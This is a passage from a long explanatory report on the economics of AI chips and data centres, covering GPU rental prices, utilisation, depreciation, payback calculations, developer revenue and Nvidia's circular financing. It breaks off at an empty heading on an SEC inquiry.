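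Credit may have pushed rents down as well as up. An owner paying 15% interest needs cash soon, so will accept a lower rent rather than leave chips idle while waiting for a better offer. A startup short of money will sublet for the same reason. Under these pressures, falling rents would lead to further cuts, as in the forced sales in the BIS model, but so far the large cuts have come mainly from one landlord.

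### How much of the capacity is working

A rented chip may be idle. The provider counts a chip as used when a customer pays for it, while the customer may count the hours it runs programs, and an engineer may count the share of its possible calculations it performs. If customers rent 95% of a provider's chips, run programs on them 70% of the time and reach 40% of peak speed while they do, the chips perform only about 27% of the calculations they could.

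Nvidia's standard monitoring tool can overstate use because it shows a chip as fully used whenever any program is running on it, even if most of its cores are waiting for data. Meta reported that the chips training its Llama 3.1 models in 2024 reached 38% to 43% of their peak speed, even though its engineers worked hard to avoid waste. The agent platform that Zheng and colleagues measured also ran well below full use, even by day. Figures far below 100% are therefore normal and do not prove that anyone bought too much capacity.

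The most extreme figure comes from a June opinion column, *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle*. Sherman (2026) argues that companies outside the AI industry leave most of their chips unused while startups cannot get any. Such companies could plausibly waste many chips, since a hospital or bank may buy a server for a few projects and cannot easily rent it to strangers. But the claim covers only chips owned by ordinary companies, not the data centres of the largest buyers.

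Hyperscalers publish no comparable measure, but they tell investors that customers want more capacity than they can supply, as Microsoft's finance chief did in January 2026. Delays in outside capacity forced Microsoft to cut its 2026 spending plan while Azure's revenue was growing 48% a year, which supports her claim. However, whether there is a shortage depends on the price. A company that charges less than the market would pay will have a queue, and a long queue at $4 an hour may be much shorter at $9.

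Order backlogs, the value of signed contracts that a provider has yet to fulfil, are stronger evidence of demand because customers have promised to pay. Microsoft's stood at $625 billion in January 2026, about ten times CoreWeave's. But the promises come from few customers, and OpenAI alone accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's backlog. A developer can honour such contracts only if its revenue or investors keep supplying the money.

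A backlog also counts all the capacity customers have reserved, whether or not they will use it. The startups now trying to sublease capacity had signed contracts that their providers reported as future revenue and that probably looked like proof of demand. If customers reserve extra chips because they fear a shortage, backlogs will be largest just before the shortage ends.

### Chips that wait for power

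Several reports suggest that many AI chips are sitting unused in storage. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that he had chips in inventory that he could not plug in. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) describes claims that Amazon receives billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia racks every month, even though some of the sites have no electricity for them. Sunil (2026), in *Amazon's $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses*, values Amazon's stored equipment at $5 billion.

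The largest estimate comes from Ed Zitron, a writer who has long argued that AI spending is a bubble. In *Where're All The AI Chips?* (2026), he estimates that more than $200 billion of GPUs are in warehouses. He thinks Nvidia's growth comes almost entirely from speculative purchases by companies that will need years to install the chips.

His best evidence concerns Microsoft. With the Guardian, he obtained data showing that the company had about 2.2 million chips in operation, worth around $50 billion and using roughly two gigawatts. In September, Bloomberg reported that only about two of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts of data centre capacity centred on AI chips. Microsoft now spends about $34 billion a quarter on short-lived equipment, so $50 billion of working GPUs looks small beside its purchases.

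The data may be incomplete, because Zitron could not establish whether they included chips set aside for OpenAI, one of Microsoft's largest customers. The power figure also looks low. Colossus 1 has around 200,000 chips and 300 megawatts of power, according to Zitron's newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, which works out at 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 2.2 million chips would need 3.3 gigawatts.

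Nvidia's revenue gives another check on the $200 billion estimate. The company's data centre sales over its last two quarters came to about $197 billion, so the estimate implies that customers have not yet switched on anything they bought in half a year. Some of this stock would be normal, because server makers need weeks to assemble a rack and data centres then have to install and test it. If three months usually pass between Nvidia's sale and a working machine, more than $100 billion of equipment will be on its way at any time, even without delays or speculative buying. That amount would also have doubled over the past year simply because Nvidia's sales did.

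Amazon's stock suggests a smaller figure. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon bought about 9% of Nvidia's data centre products in 2025. If other customers held stock in the same proportion to their purchases as Amazon, which held $5 billion, the total would be about $55 billion. Amazon may not be typical, and its share of purchases may have changed, but its power problems are among the best known. Hyperscalers also brought Vera Rubin into production quickly, which is hard to reconcile with a general delay of years.

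SemiAnalysis objects to a premise behind many such estimates. It disputes claims that half of the US data centres planned for 2026 are late, and says they rely on forecasts that treat every press release as a real project. A developer that announces a gigawatt without land or a grid connection will never build it, so the project is not delayed and no chips are waiting to be installed there. SemiAnalysis sells its own forecasts to technology companies and investors who hope construction is on schedule, so it has a stake in its argument, as Zitron does in his. Its point nevertheless weakens any estimate that starts from announced projects.

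High chip rental prices are another reason to doubt the larger number. A company with a B200 in a warehouse gives up around $8 an hour, or about $70,000 a year, so it would pay a great deal for space in someone else's building. If no space is available at any price, the chip still loses value, but the loss is hard to see because companies generally start depreciating equipment only when it enters service.

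Companies may have sound reasons to buy chips before the power arrives. A buyer that cancels an order may lose its place in the queue, and a site that opens without chips earns nothing. Stored chips are partly the insurance described earlier. They become a serious problem if many sites connect to power at once, because the whole stock would reach the rental market within a few months. 中财网 reports concern that chip supply may in future exceed what data centres can install.

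### When a busy chip does work priced below cost

A data centre can be full of paying tenants whose own customers do not pay enough to cover the rent. Where's Your Ed At's *Don't Look Up* estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI will spend $100 billion on computing in 2026 and had to raise more than $200 billion from investors. Part of the demand for chips therefore comes from investors' money rather than from users. This does not prove that the two companies sell inference at a loss, because the money also pays for research, training and spending in later years.

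Prices since the summer have made the gap harder to close. According to Parekh, B200 rents rose 48% between late August and late November, while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. A developer renting at market prices would need about 2.9 times as many tokens from each chip to keep the same margin (1.48 divided by 0.51). Newer models and better software may provide some of that increase, and Anthropic rents most of its chips on contracts whose prices do not follow the market from week to week. Parekh sees the same numbers as a sign of healthy demand, since cheaper tokens led to more use, which raised rents. Both readings can be true, because customers would also use more tokens if developers sold them below cost.

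Idle time adds to the cost of each token. Ornn Data (2026), in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, calculates that running an open-weight model on rented chips costs 12 to 35 cents per million output tokens if the chips are fully used, and 30 to 88 cents at 40% utilisation. A company that bases its price on full use but attracts too few requests will lose money. Ornn also argues that cheap open models keep old chips in demand, but it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because its business is the chip rental market.

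Subscriptions hide the gap between what users pay and what their computing costs. Suppose four users each pay $20 a month, and one of them uses $60 of computing while the others use $5 each. The developer takes in $80 and spends $75. If AI agents then double everyone's use, its computing bill rises to $150 while its income stays at $80. The chips are busier, but the developer loses $70 a month. Ornn notes that developers can reset subscription allowances. If this one cut them to stop the losses, part of the demand for chips would disappear even if no customer cancelled.

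The chip owner may not notice any of this for a while, since it collects rent whether or not its tenants make money. Its risk is that investors stop covering the tenants' losses. A provider with five-year contracts would then be owed money by tenants who could not pay, and would have to find new ones at whatever price the market offered.

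## Can the revenue pay for chips that age quickly?

Investors can cover a tenant's losses for a few years, but in the long run the money for AI chips has to come from the people who use the models. That revenue has to arrive before newer chips make the current ones obsolete.

### The payback condition

A chip pays for itself if its annual revenue covers its purchase price divided by its useful life in years, its running costs, and its cost of capital. The cost of capital is the return that lenders and shareholders require on the money tied up in the chip.

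A company that pays $50,000 for each installed chip and rents it out 70% of the time, or 6,132 hours a year, would spend $2.72 per rented hour on hardware alone if the chip lasts three years and $1.36 if it lasts six. The $50,000 price is about what Nvidia takes in per Blackwell chip, assuming it receives $25 billion per gigawatt and each chip needs two kilowatts.

Power, space and staff cost $3,000 a year, which adds 49 cents an hour. The table also includes a 10% cost of capital, calculated like a loan repaid in equal yearly instalments, but leaves out the cost of the building. The last column shows what the chip must earn per hour in its first year if rents fall 30% a year.

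| Useful life | Hardware alone | All costs, steady rent | All costs, first-year rent if rents fall 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $2.72 | $3.77 | $5.05 |
| 4 years | $2.04 | $3.06 | $4.64 |
| 5 years | $1.63 | $2.64 | $4.47 |
| 6 years | $1.36 | $2.36 | $4.41 |

A chip that lasts six years instead of three needs 37% less rent to pay for itself if rents stay steady, but only 13% less if rents fall 30% a year. When rents fall that fast, the chip earns about three-quarters of its lifetime revenue in the first three years, even if it works perfectly for all six.

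At $6.62 an hour, the lowest early-December price for a B200, the chip would earn back its purchase price in about 16 months. Few owners will collect that much for long, and those with five-year contracts get far less. But these contracts are usually take-or-pay, so the rent is steady, and a steady $1.85 an hour covers all the costs in the table over five years. Even Microsoft's contract with IREN pays more than that, at about $2.20.

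### How long chips last in the accounts

Large technology companies used to spread the cost of a server over three or four years, but they now use five or six, according to Cooper's *Hyperscaler depreciation* (2026). In early 2025, Amazon cut the depreciation period for some of its equipment from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development. Meta raised the period for most of its servers to five and a half years in the same reporting season. Microsoft and Alphabet depreciate theirs over six years, according to Wallstreetcn's *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？* (2026). In July 2026, Microsoft lengthened the depreciation period for its data centres, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026).

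Dubach (2026) reports in *AI Capex Arms Race* that Amazon expected its depreciation change to lower operating income by $700 million in 2025, on top of a $920 million charge for equipment it retired early. Annual depreciation at Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had reached about $116 billion by June 2026, nearly double what it was two years earlier.

Michael Burry estimated in late 2025 that the big technology companies would understate their depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". His figure would be larger if he based it on today's budgets. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta will spend roughly $490 billion on equipment in 2026. If all that equipment lasted three years and the companies spread the cost over six, they would understate depreciation on that one year's purchases by about $200 billion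 by the end of 2028.

Assuming a chip will last longer only postpones the expense. Suppose a company spreads the cost of a $50,000 chip over six years, then decides after two that it will last only four in total. It has $33,333 left to write off, so its yearly charge doubles from $8,333 to $16,667. Its cash payments don't change, which makes cash flow harder to inflate than profit. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, turned negative over the 12 months to June 2026 for the first time since 2023 (Chang, *AI's payback math*, 2026). But, as with CoreWeave's loss in 2025, rapid expansion alone could explain that.

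Cooper is not persuaded that the companies' estimates are unreasonable. Under accounting rules, useful life is the period a company expects to use an asset, so two companies can honestly give the same chip different lives. A company that plans to sell its chips after three years should subtract the resale price before spreading the cost, which narrows the difference in yearly expense. Managers who choose too long a life have to explain a loss later, as Amazon did.

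He worries more about a rule that lets US companies depreciate a whole system as one asset. International rules require separate schedules for its major parts. Say a $50,000 system contains $40,000 of chips that last four years and $10,000 of racks and power equipment that last ten. Separate schedules give a charge of $11,000 a year for the first four years. A single schedule based on the cost-weighted average life of 5.2 years gives $9,615. Early profits therefore look too high even when the estimated life of each part is accurate.

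### The case for a three-year life

In *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025), Kshirsagar and Chen estimate that AI chips actually last one to three years. They cite an anonymous Google architect who said chips running at 60–70% utilisation last one or two years, or three at most. They also argue that chips become uncompetitive before they fail, because an answer from a three-year-old H100 costs about five times as much as one from a Blackwell system.

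Kshirsagar and Chen give the example of a company that invests $100 billion a year, half of it in computing hardware. Spread over the hardware's actual three-year life, that half costs $16.7 billion a year, but the company spreads it over six years and reports $8.3 billion. They call the $8.3 billion difference a capital subsidy, because it lets cloud companies and their partners charge low prices and still report a profit. For an industry that invests $300 billion a year, they put the subsidy at $25 billion a year, or $75 billion over three years.

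The three-year total is too low on their own assumptions. If the industry invests $300 billion every year, the shortfall is $25 billion in the first year, $50 billion in the second and $75 billion in the third, for a total of $150 billion. "Subsidy" is also a loose word for this shortfall, since nobody gives the companies money. Assuming a longer chip life helps them only if investors take the reported profit at face value or managers use it to set prices.

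Their evidence for the one-to-three-year life has weakened too. If chips regularly failed within three years, few of Nvidia's A100s, introduced in 2020, would still be working. But in September 2026 customers were renting almost all the A100s on offer. Some of those chips were made after 2020.

### Do old chips keep earning?

*AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, suggested a market test. If old chips had years of useful work left, customers would pay well to rent them. In December 2025 customers seemed unwilling to. The H100's rent had fallen 70% from its peak of more than $8 an hour, and on 17 December Silicon Data put it at $2.10 and the A100's at $1. By late November 2026 the H100 was back up to $2.95 in Ornn's index, so the test now favours longer lives, though that may reverse if the shortage ends.

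In *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (September 2026), Ornn argued that old chips are still in demand. Between March and September, the share of listed A100 capacity that customers rented rose from 74% to 90%. Listed capacity also grew by 13%, so customers were renting about 37% more capacity in total. The spot price, the price for immediate use, rose 20%.

According to Ornn, open-weight models help older chips compete because their users can choose the cheapest hardware. Ornn estimates that, on fully used chips, a million output tokens from gpt-oss-120b cost 12 cents on the older A100 and 27 cents on the H100. That model is sparse, meaning it uses only a small part of its weights for each token. For a dense model, which uses all its weights every time, the cost was 28 cents on the A100 and 26 cents on the H100. An old chip at a low rent can win work that tolerates slower hardware,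 such as overnight jobs and long-running agents.

Several details weaken the comparison. The sparse results for the A100 and the H100 come from different testers using different software, and Ornn estimated the dense result for the A100 instead of measuring it. Its occupancy figures cover only chips that providers list for on-demand rental, which may be a small part of all A100s. Ornn acknowledges that it has not shown that open models caused the higher occupancy. A general shortage would also have filled old chips. Ornn has a commercial interest in the rental market, which is another reason for caution.

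Ornn's price for a five-year A100 contract is 80% of its one-month price, which suggests that traders expect the chip's rent to fall only about 11% a year. But the A100 has already lost most of its original price, so it has less left to lose. The ratio is lower for newer chips. The B200's five-year price is 54% of its one-month price, and the implied rent in its fourth and fifth years is 31% of the one-month price. That is a fall of about 30% a year, the rate in the table above. These prices are analysts' estimates, and nobody has to trade at them.

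A rough test is still possible for a new chip, the B200. It rented for $6.38 an hour in early September, and 54% of that is about $3.43 an hour for five years. The $50,000 chip needs to earn $2.64 an hour, so it would pay off if the owner could have signed a five-year contract at the $3.43 rate.

Nvidia's own claims support the view that chips are ageing faster. The company said Blackwell cuts the cost per token of open-weight models to as little as a tenth of the previous generation's, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Shows Blackwell Slashing AI Inference Costs By 10X With Open Models*. Ornn found a much smaller gap between the B200 and the H100, of 1.6 to 1.8 times. Its figures use market rents, which owners of old chips can lower until customers find the chips worth using. The new chip's technical advantage therefore reduces the income of the old chip's owner.

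How low an old chip's rent can fall depends on the supply of new chips. While new chips are scarce, customers will pay for old ones too. Once there are enough new chips for everyone, the old chip's rent drops towards its running costs. Microsoft's Satya Nadella argued in November that better software can keep old hardware productive for longer, but software that also speeds up new chips does not close the gap between old and new.

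Rajgopal adds that a working chip may be worth far less than its book value. If new chips do 50% more work per dollar each year, then after two years a company could replace the capacity of a $50,000 chip for about $22,000, but the chip's book value on a six-year depreciation schedule would still be $33,333. The company has not necessarily broken an accounting rule, but a rival that buys now needs much less rental income to earn the same return.

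### How much revenue there is

Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The company calculates this by scaling up 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscription charges to a full year. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, more than in the first half of the year. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. Axios explained in October that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, so the two companies' figures are not directly comparable.

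Cloud companies do not report AI revenue separately in their main results. Microsoft published Azure's quarterly revenue for the first time in October. It was $33.2 billion, up 48% from a year earlier (Bishop, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*, 2026). Google Cloud took in $24.8 billion in the second quarter, up 82%, according to Moyo's *Azure cracks $100bn as AI boosts Microsoft cloud* (2026). Each company's quarterly cloud revenue rose by about $11 billion over the year, which is a rough upper limit on how much new revenue AI brought in.

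| Company | What it sells | Latest revenue, converted to a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, data centre products | Chips and systems | $430 billion |
| Microsoft Azure | Cloud computing, including AI | $133 billion |
| Google Cloud | Cloud computing and software, including AI | $99 billion |
| Anthropic | Models | $81 billion |
| OpenAI | Models | about $50 billion |

Adding up the figures in this table would count some money several times. A user's subscription is revenue for OpenAI, which pays part of it to Microsoft for computing, and Microsoft then spends some of that on Nvidia's chips. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion in the three months to September 2026, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). The Next Web reported that OpenAI's revenue in the same period was also about $10 billion.

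Money for chips can come from investors as well as users. Cape Fear Advisors reports in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. Microsoft therefore received more from OpenAI than OpenAI received from all its customers. That money was real income for Microsoft, but it does not show that users will pay for the chips.

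Counting only the model developers' revenue has the opposite problem, because it leaves out AI that companies use in their own products. Meta's quarterly revenue rose 26%, or about $13 billion, to $64.6 billion. Better AI for choosing advertisements may have produced some of that increase, but Meta does not charge separately for that AI.

Anthropic's accounts show more directly whether users pay for computing. Sacra, a research firm that studies technology companies, puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expense at $9.9 billion in the third quarter. Revenue was 1.72 times that expense, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter, mainly because Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity. The expense includes research and training, so users' payments covered all of Anthropic's computing with money left over.

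Anthropic has also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. To keep revenue at 1.72 times computing expense, it would need about $122 billion of revenue in that year, 50% more than its current rate. A further $381 billion falls due between then and the end of 2030, which would require about $200 billion of revenue a year. Some of the contracts are take-or-pay, meaning Anthropic must pay even if it doesn't use the computing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that if he bought enough computing for $1 trillion of revenue and got $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

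### Falling token prices and rising use

Revenue from tokens is the price per token multiplied by the number sold. If the price falls 70% a year, as Zhang and colleagues found for models of a given quality, customers must use 3.3 times as many tokens as the year before to keep revenue level.

Use has grown faster than that where outsiders can measure it. Galaxy's *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure* reports that traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, grew 125-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. Open-weight models went from 27% of that traffic to 75%. Use of closed models, which cost more, grew only about 43-fold, compared with about 350-fold for open ones, so spending rose much less than the number of tokens. Some of OpenRouter's growth came from customers moving from other channels, and Galaxy invests in this industry.

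Dubach reports Epoch AI's finding that the cost of reaching a fixed test score fell even faster, by a median factor of 50 a year, and 200 a year after January 2024. Customers save less than that because most move to better models instead of paying less for old ones.

Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, thinks rising use will outweigh falling prices and raise developers' costs. In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* (2025), a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), he cites estimates that the cost per million tokens fell from $20 in late 2022 to 40 cents in August 2025. Over a slightly longer period, the tokens in a typical business query rose from under 220 to 22,000, because newer models work through many intermediate steps before answering.

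By those figures, a query now costs about 0.9 cents instead of 0.4, roughly twice as much. Storm also cites a tenfold rise in inference costs over two years. Most of that rise would then have to come from more queries, many of which bring in revenue. He also overstates the growth in computing. He turns a hundredfold rise in tokens into a two-hundredfold rise in computing because each token needs two operations per weight, but that was equally true before.

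When token prices fall, the cause matters more to a chip's owner than the size of the drop. If better software lets the chip produce twice as many tokens and the price halves, the chip earns as much per hour as before. If the price halves because rivals have bought better chips, the old chip produces the same number of tokens and earns half as much.

### The gap as critics and defenders compute it

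In 2024, David Cahn of Sequoia Capital published the best-known estimate of the revenue needed to pay for AI data centres. He doubled Nvidia's yearly data centre revenue to cover the rest of a data centre's costs, then doubled it again because companies selling AI services need a margin of about half. This gave $600 billion a year, far more than AI companies were earning. At Nvidia's current rate of $430 billion, the same calculation gives about $1.7 trillion.

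But that is how much customers must pay over the whole life of one year's chips. If the chips last five years, that comes to about $345 billion a year for this year's purchases. If purchases have doubled every year, the chips from the four earlier years add about $320 billion, for a total near $670 billion a year. Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $131 billion, but part of the remaining $540 billion is for chips that Google, Meta and others use for their own products, or that businesses rent directly.

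The revenue requirement will keep rising even if Nvidia's sales stop growing, because newer, larger purchases will replace older, smaller ones in the total. It would reach the full $1.7 trillion after five years of sales at today's pace. For the two developers to meet it alone, their revenue would have to grow about 67% a year.

Storm relies on forecasts of similar amounts. The consulting firm Bain estimated that AI companies will need $2 trillion of revenue a year by 2030 and will fall $800 billion short. JPMorgan calculated that the industry needs $650 billion a year indefinitely to earn 10% on the investment it expects by 2030, which Storm puts at $5 trillion to $7 trillion.

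JPMorgan's figure may be too low. It is exactly 10% of $6.5 trillion, which suggests that it covers investors' return but not the cost of replacing worn-out chips. If two-thirds of the $6.5 trillion is spent on equipment that lasts five years, replacing it at the same prices would cost another $870 billion a year. With a three-year life, that rises to $1.4 trillion. Better chips would lower the cost, because the industry could buy the same computing power for less.

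Kshirsagar and Chen's estimate has the opposite problem. They raise Bain's gap from $800 billion to more than $1.5 trillion by dividing a yearly capital need of $290–350 billion by a return of 15–20%. That gives the capital needed to earn $290–350 billion in profit, not the revenue a company needs. A company that spends $300 billion a year on assets lasting five years has, in the long run, about $750 billion invested in them. It therefore needs yearly revenue of $300 billion for replacement and about $110 billion for a 15% return, plus running costs.

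Revenue has already passed some of the critics' figures. Dubach expected the whole industry to earn $80–120 billion from AI in 2026, and two companies alone now exceed that rate. Storm cited Ed Zitron's estimate that OpenAI spent more than $12.4 billion on inference in the seven quarters to September 2025 and earned at least $6.8 billion, and concluded that revenue might never cover the cost. OpenAI's reported revenue of $13.07 billion for 2025 alone suggests that it earned much more than that minimum.

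Defenders also argue that inference is profitable once the chips are in place. The software engineer Sean Goedecke estimated that running a model on older A100s that last five years costs about $1 per million tokens, nearly all of it for the hardware. OpenAI charges $4.50 per million for GPT-5.4-mini, which would leave a gross margin of 78%. Goedecke doesn't know how large OpenAI's models are, so he may have underestimated the cost. He also assumes the chips stay busy and leaves out research, training and staff. Those costs help explain how OpenAI could earn a good margin on each answer and still have the $10.9 billion adjusted operating loss that The Next Web reported for the third quarter.

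### Which assumptions decide the result

In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, payback depends on useful lives, utilisation and customers' willingness to pay. These factors are not equally important. The table starts with the $50,000 chip, which needs $4.47 an hour in its first year, assuming a five-year life, 70% use, a 10% cost of capital and rents that fall 30% a year. It then changes one assumption at a time.

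| Assumption changed | From | To | First-year rent needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in rents | 10% | 50% | $3.16 to about $6.10 |
| Share of hours rented | 90% | 50% | $3.48 to $6.26 |
| Price of the chip | $40,000 | $50,000 | $3.74 to $4.47 |
| Useful life | 6 years | 3 years | $4.41 to $5.05 |
| Cost of capital | 10% | 15% | $4.47 to $4.81 |

Whether chips last three or six years gets most of the attention, but it changes the answer by 64 cents. The fall in rents and the share of hours rented each change it by almost $3, and they tend to worsen together because owners with idle chips cut their prices.

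Both depend on whether spending by users grows as fast as the supply of computing. Rents can hold up if other developers grow like Anthropic, whose revenue in the third quarter exceeded that of the previous six months. If they grow as OpenAI has since September, many of the chips now on order will have to recover their cost at rents closer to $2 than to $7. At $2, the $50,000 chip would not pay for itself at 70% use even if it lasted six years.

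## How does the spending affect company valuations?

A share is worth the cash that investors expect the company to produce for them, discounted for the wait. At a required return of 10%, for example, $110 in a year is worth $100 today. Analysts usually start the calculation from free cash flow. Building AI data centres lowers the chip buyer's free cash flow now in return for income it expects later. For the chip seller, the same spending is revenue now.

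Suppose a cloud company spends $100 billion on chips and buildings and expects them to bring in $30 billion a year, after running costs, for five years. At a 10% discount rate, that income is worth about $114 billion today, so the project adds about $14 billion to the company's value even though it uses $100 billion of cash. If the income turns out to be $25 billion a year, it is worth only about $95 billion, and shareholders lose about $5 billion. The chip supplier's profit is the same in both cases. If $60 billion of the spending goes on chips at a 75% gross margin, the supplier earns a gross profit of $45 billion before the cloud company knows how much income the project will bring in.

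### Why suppliers are more exposed

When a cloud company stops buying chips, its free cash flow recovers right away and it still owns the chips it has, but its supplier loses the sales. A supplier's orders also depend on how fast its customers' chip fleets grow, so orders can fall even while customers are using more chips than ever.

Suppose customers own 100 chips, replace 20% of them every year and want 50% more. They order 70 chips, 50 for growth and 20 as replacements. If they want only 20% more the next year, they order 60, half for growth and half as replacements.

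| Year | Fleet at the start | Growth | Chips for growth | Replacements | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50% | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| 2 | 150 | 20% | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 3 | 180 | 20% | 36 | 36 | 72 |

Orders fall by 14% in the second year even though the fleet grows by a fifth. The fleet would have to grow by 27% to keep orders at 70. If it stopped growing, orders would drop to 30, a fall of 57%. Economists call this the accelerator effect, and it also causes the drop in spending after 2027 that Wachter and Wachter's model predicts.

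Based on its latest quarter, Nvidia's operating income would fall by about 16% if it sold 14% fewer products at the same prices. If it sold the same number at prices 14% lower, operating income would fall by 21%, because production costs would not change. If both happened, operating income would fall by 34%.

A company's share price can fall much further than its profit because the price also depends on expected growth. A company whose profit grows at a steady rate is worth next year's profit divided by the required return minus the growth rate. If the required return is 10%, a company growing 5% a year is worth 20 times next year's profit, and one growing 2% a year is worth 12.5 times. If profit falls by 16% and investors cut their growth forecast from 5% to 2%, the shares lose almost half their value.

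Doubts about AI spending can affect the share prices of chip suppliers and buyers differently. In January 2025, DeepSeek's cheap and capable models made investors doubt that developers would need so many chips. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, while Microsoft's fell about 2% and Meta's rose about 2%. Cheaper AI threatened Nvidia's orders but could lower Meta's costs.

### Circular financing, step by step

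In circular financing, a supplier funds or guarantees a customer that then buys from that supplier. In the simplest version, a chip company pays $10 billion for shares in an AI developer, and the developer spends the money on chips that cost $2.5 billion to make. The chip company reports $10 billion of revenue and $7.5 billion of gross profit. Its cash falls by $2.5 billion, and it now holds shares in the developer.

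If the developer succeeds, the shares are worth at least $10 billion and the chip company's profit was real. If it fails, the chip company has in effect given the chips away. Its revenue looks the same in both cases until the outcome is known. If investors expect the $7.5 billion profit to recur every year and pay 20 times profit, the deal would add $150 billion to the chip company's market value without bringing in any cash.

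Nvidia described a real deal of this kind, though with a guarantee instead of cash, in its report for the quarter to July 2026. It concerns a campus in Pike County, Ohio, that the developer SB Energy is building in nine phases. The deal works as follows:

1. An affiliate of OpenAI rents data centre space on the campus for about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment. The lease on each phase runs for 20 years.
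2. OpenAI does not yet have a satisfactory credit rating, so Nvidia guarantees part of the rent and power payments, up to a total of $105 billion.
3. In exchange, the site will host only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions.
4. Each guarantee generally takes effect when its lease begins. Nvidia expects SB Energy to complete the first phase in the financial year that starts in early 2028.
5. If OpenAI defaults in certain ways, Nvidia has to pay. The guaranteed amount shrinks over the lease, and the guarantees end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory rating.

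If Nvidia earns the $40 billion per gigawatt it hopes to from Vera Rubin systems, equipping the site would bring it roughly $170 billion in sales. Nvidia could therefore still profit overall even if it eventually paid a large part of the guarantee. But a default would probably come during a slump, when other customers were also cutting orders. Nvidia can also choose to support another 3.8 gigawatts at the site.

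### Nvidia's commitments and stakes

Shilov puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion in October 2026, which equals the sum of three amounts that Nvidia has disclosed.

| Commitment, 25 October 2026 | Amount | When Nvidia has to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Parts and manufacturing capacity | $390 billion | As suppliers deliver |
| Guarantees for partners and customers | up to $118 billion | If the tenant defaults |
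| Cloud capacity from neoclouds | $32 billion | If neither other customers nor Nvidia itself use the capacity |

Only the last two, $150 billion or 28% of the total, support customers. The rest secures parts for Nvidia's own products.

After the Ohio deal, the guarantees were far larger than the neocloud commitments, but the neocloud agreements affect today's orders more directly. A neocloud buys Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia promises to rent capacity on them. The neocloud can take the capacity back at any time and sell it to someone else at a better price, which reduces what Nvidia owes. The promise costs Nvidia little while rents are high, but if rents collapse, Nvidia has to pay for capacity that neoclouds can't rent to others, just as its chip sales weaken. These commitments fell from $36 billion in July to $32 billion in October, perhaps because neoclouds found other customers, though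 Nvidia's own use of the capacity also reduces them.

Nvidia owns shares in many companies that buy its chips (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years*). Its stakes rose from about $40 billion in January 2026 to $109.7 billion on 25 October. The October total includes $65.5 billion held mostly in private companies (webindia123, 2026, *NVIDIA's investments in other companies surge to USD 109.7 billion, revenue doubles*). In those nine months Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares, almost 12 times as much as a year earlier and nearly as much as the $61.2 billion it spent buying back its own shares (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*).

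These stakes also affect Nvidia's reported profit. In the six months to July 2026, gains on shares came to $23.7 billion, 17% of its income before tax. Rising valuations of AI companies therefore raised Nvidia's profit, separately from its chip sales to them. In the next quarter, the gains were only $1.8 billion.

### How such deals can inflate demand

A supplier's financial support can work like a hidden price cut. Suppose a neocloud borrows $10 billion for chips, and a guarantee from Nvidia lowers its interest rate from 13% to 8%. The neocloud saves $500 million a year and can afford chips it would otherwise have refused. Nvidia still records the full price and its usual margin, so an outsider sees strong demand at $40,000 a chip when the customer might have paid only $35,000 without the guarantee.

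Nvidia's support can also affect other companies' figures. When Nvidia promises to rent computing capacity from a neocloud, the neocloud can show lenders the contract as signed business. The neocloud borrows against it to buy more chips, and both the chip order and the rental contract look like evidence that users want more computing.

Nvidia's accounts give a rough upper limit on how much of its revenue could be its own investment coming back. Its data centre sales were about $272 billion in the nine months to October. If every dollar it spent on shares had returned as a chip order, those orders would account for 21% of these sales. The true share is probably lower, because Nvidia also invested in companies that finance infrastructure and in others that buy few chips. The effect of guarantees is harder to limit, because a guarantee can support a large loan without any upfront payment.

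Tunguz points to another form of credit. Nvidia's customers took an average of 60 days to pay in the quarter to July, up from 45 the quarter before, and owed it $63 billion. The extra 15 days amount to about $16 billion of lending. He links the increase to buyers other than hyperscalers, because their purchases were growing faster and they need more financing. However, Nvidia says it allows 90 days to a year for payment on some purchases by investment-grade customers, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default. Much of the extra time may therefore have gone to its safest buyers.

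### Nvidia's defence and the SEC inquiry

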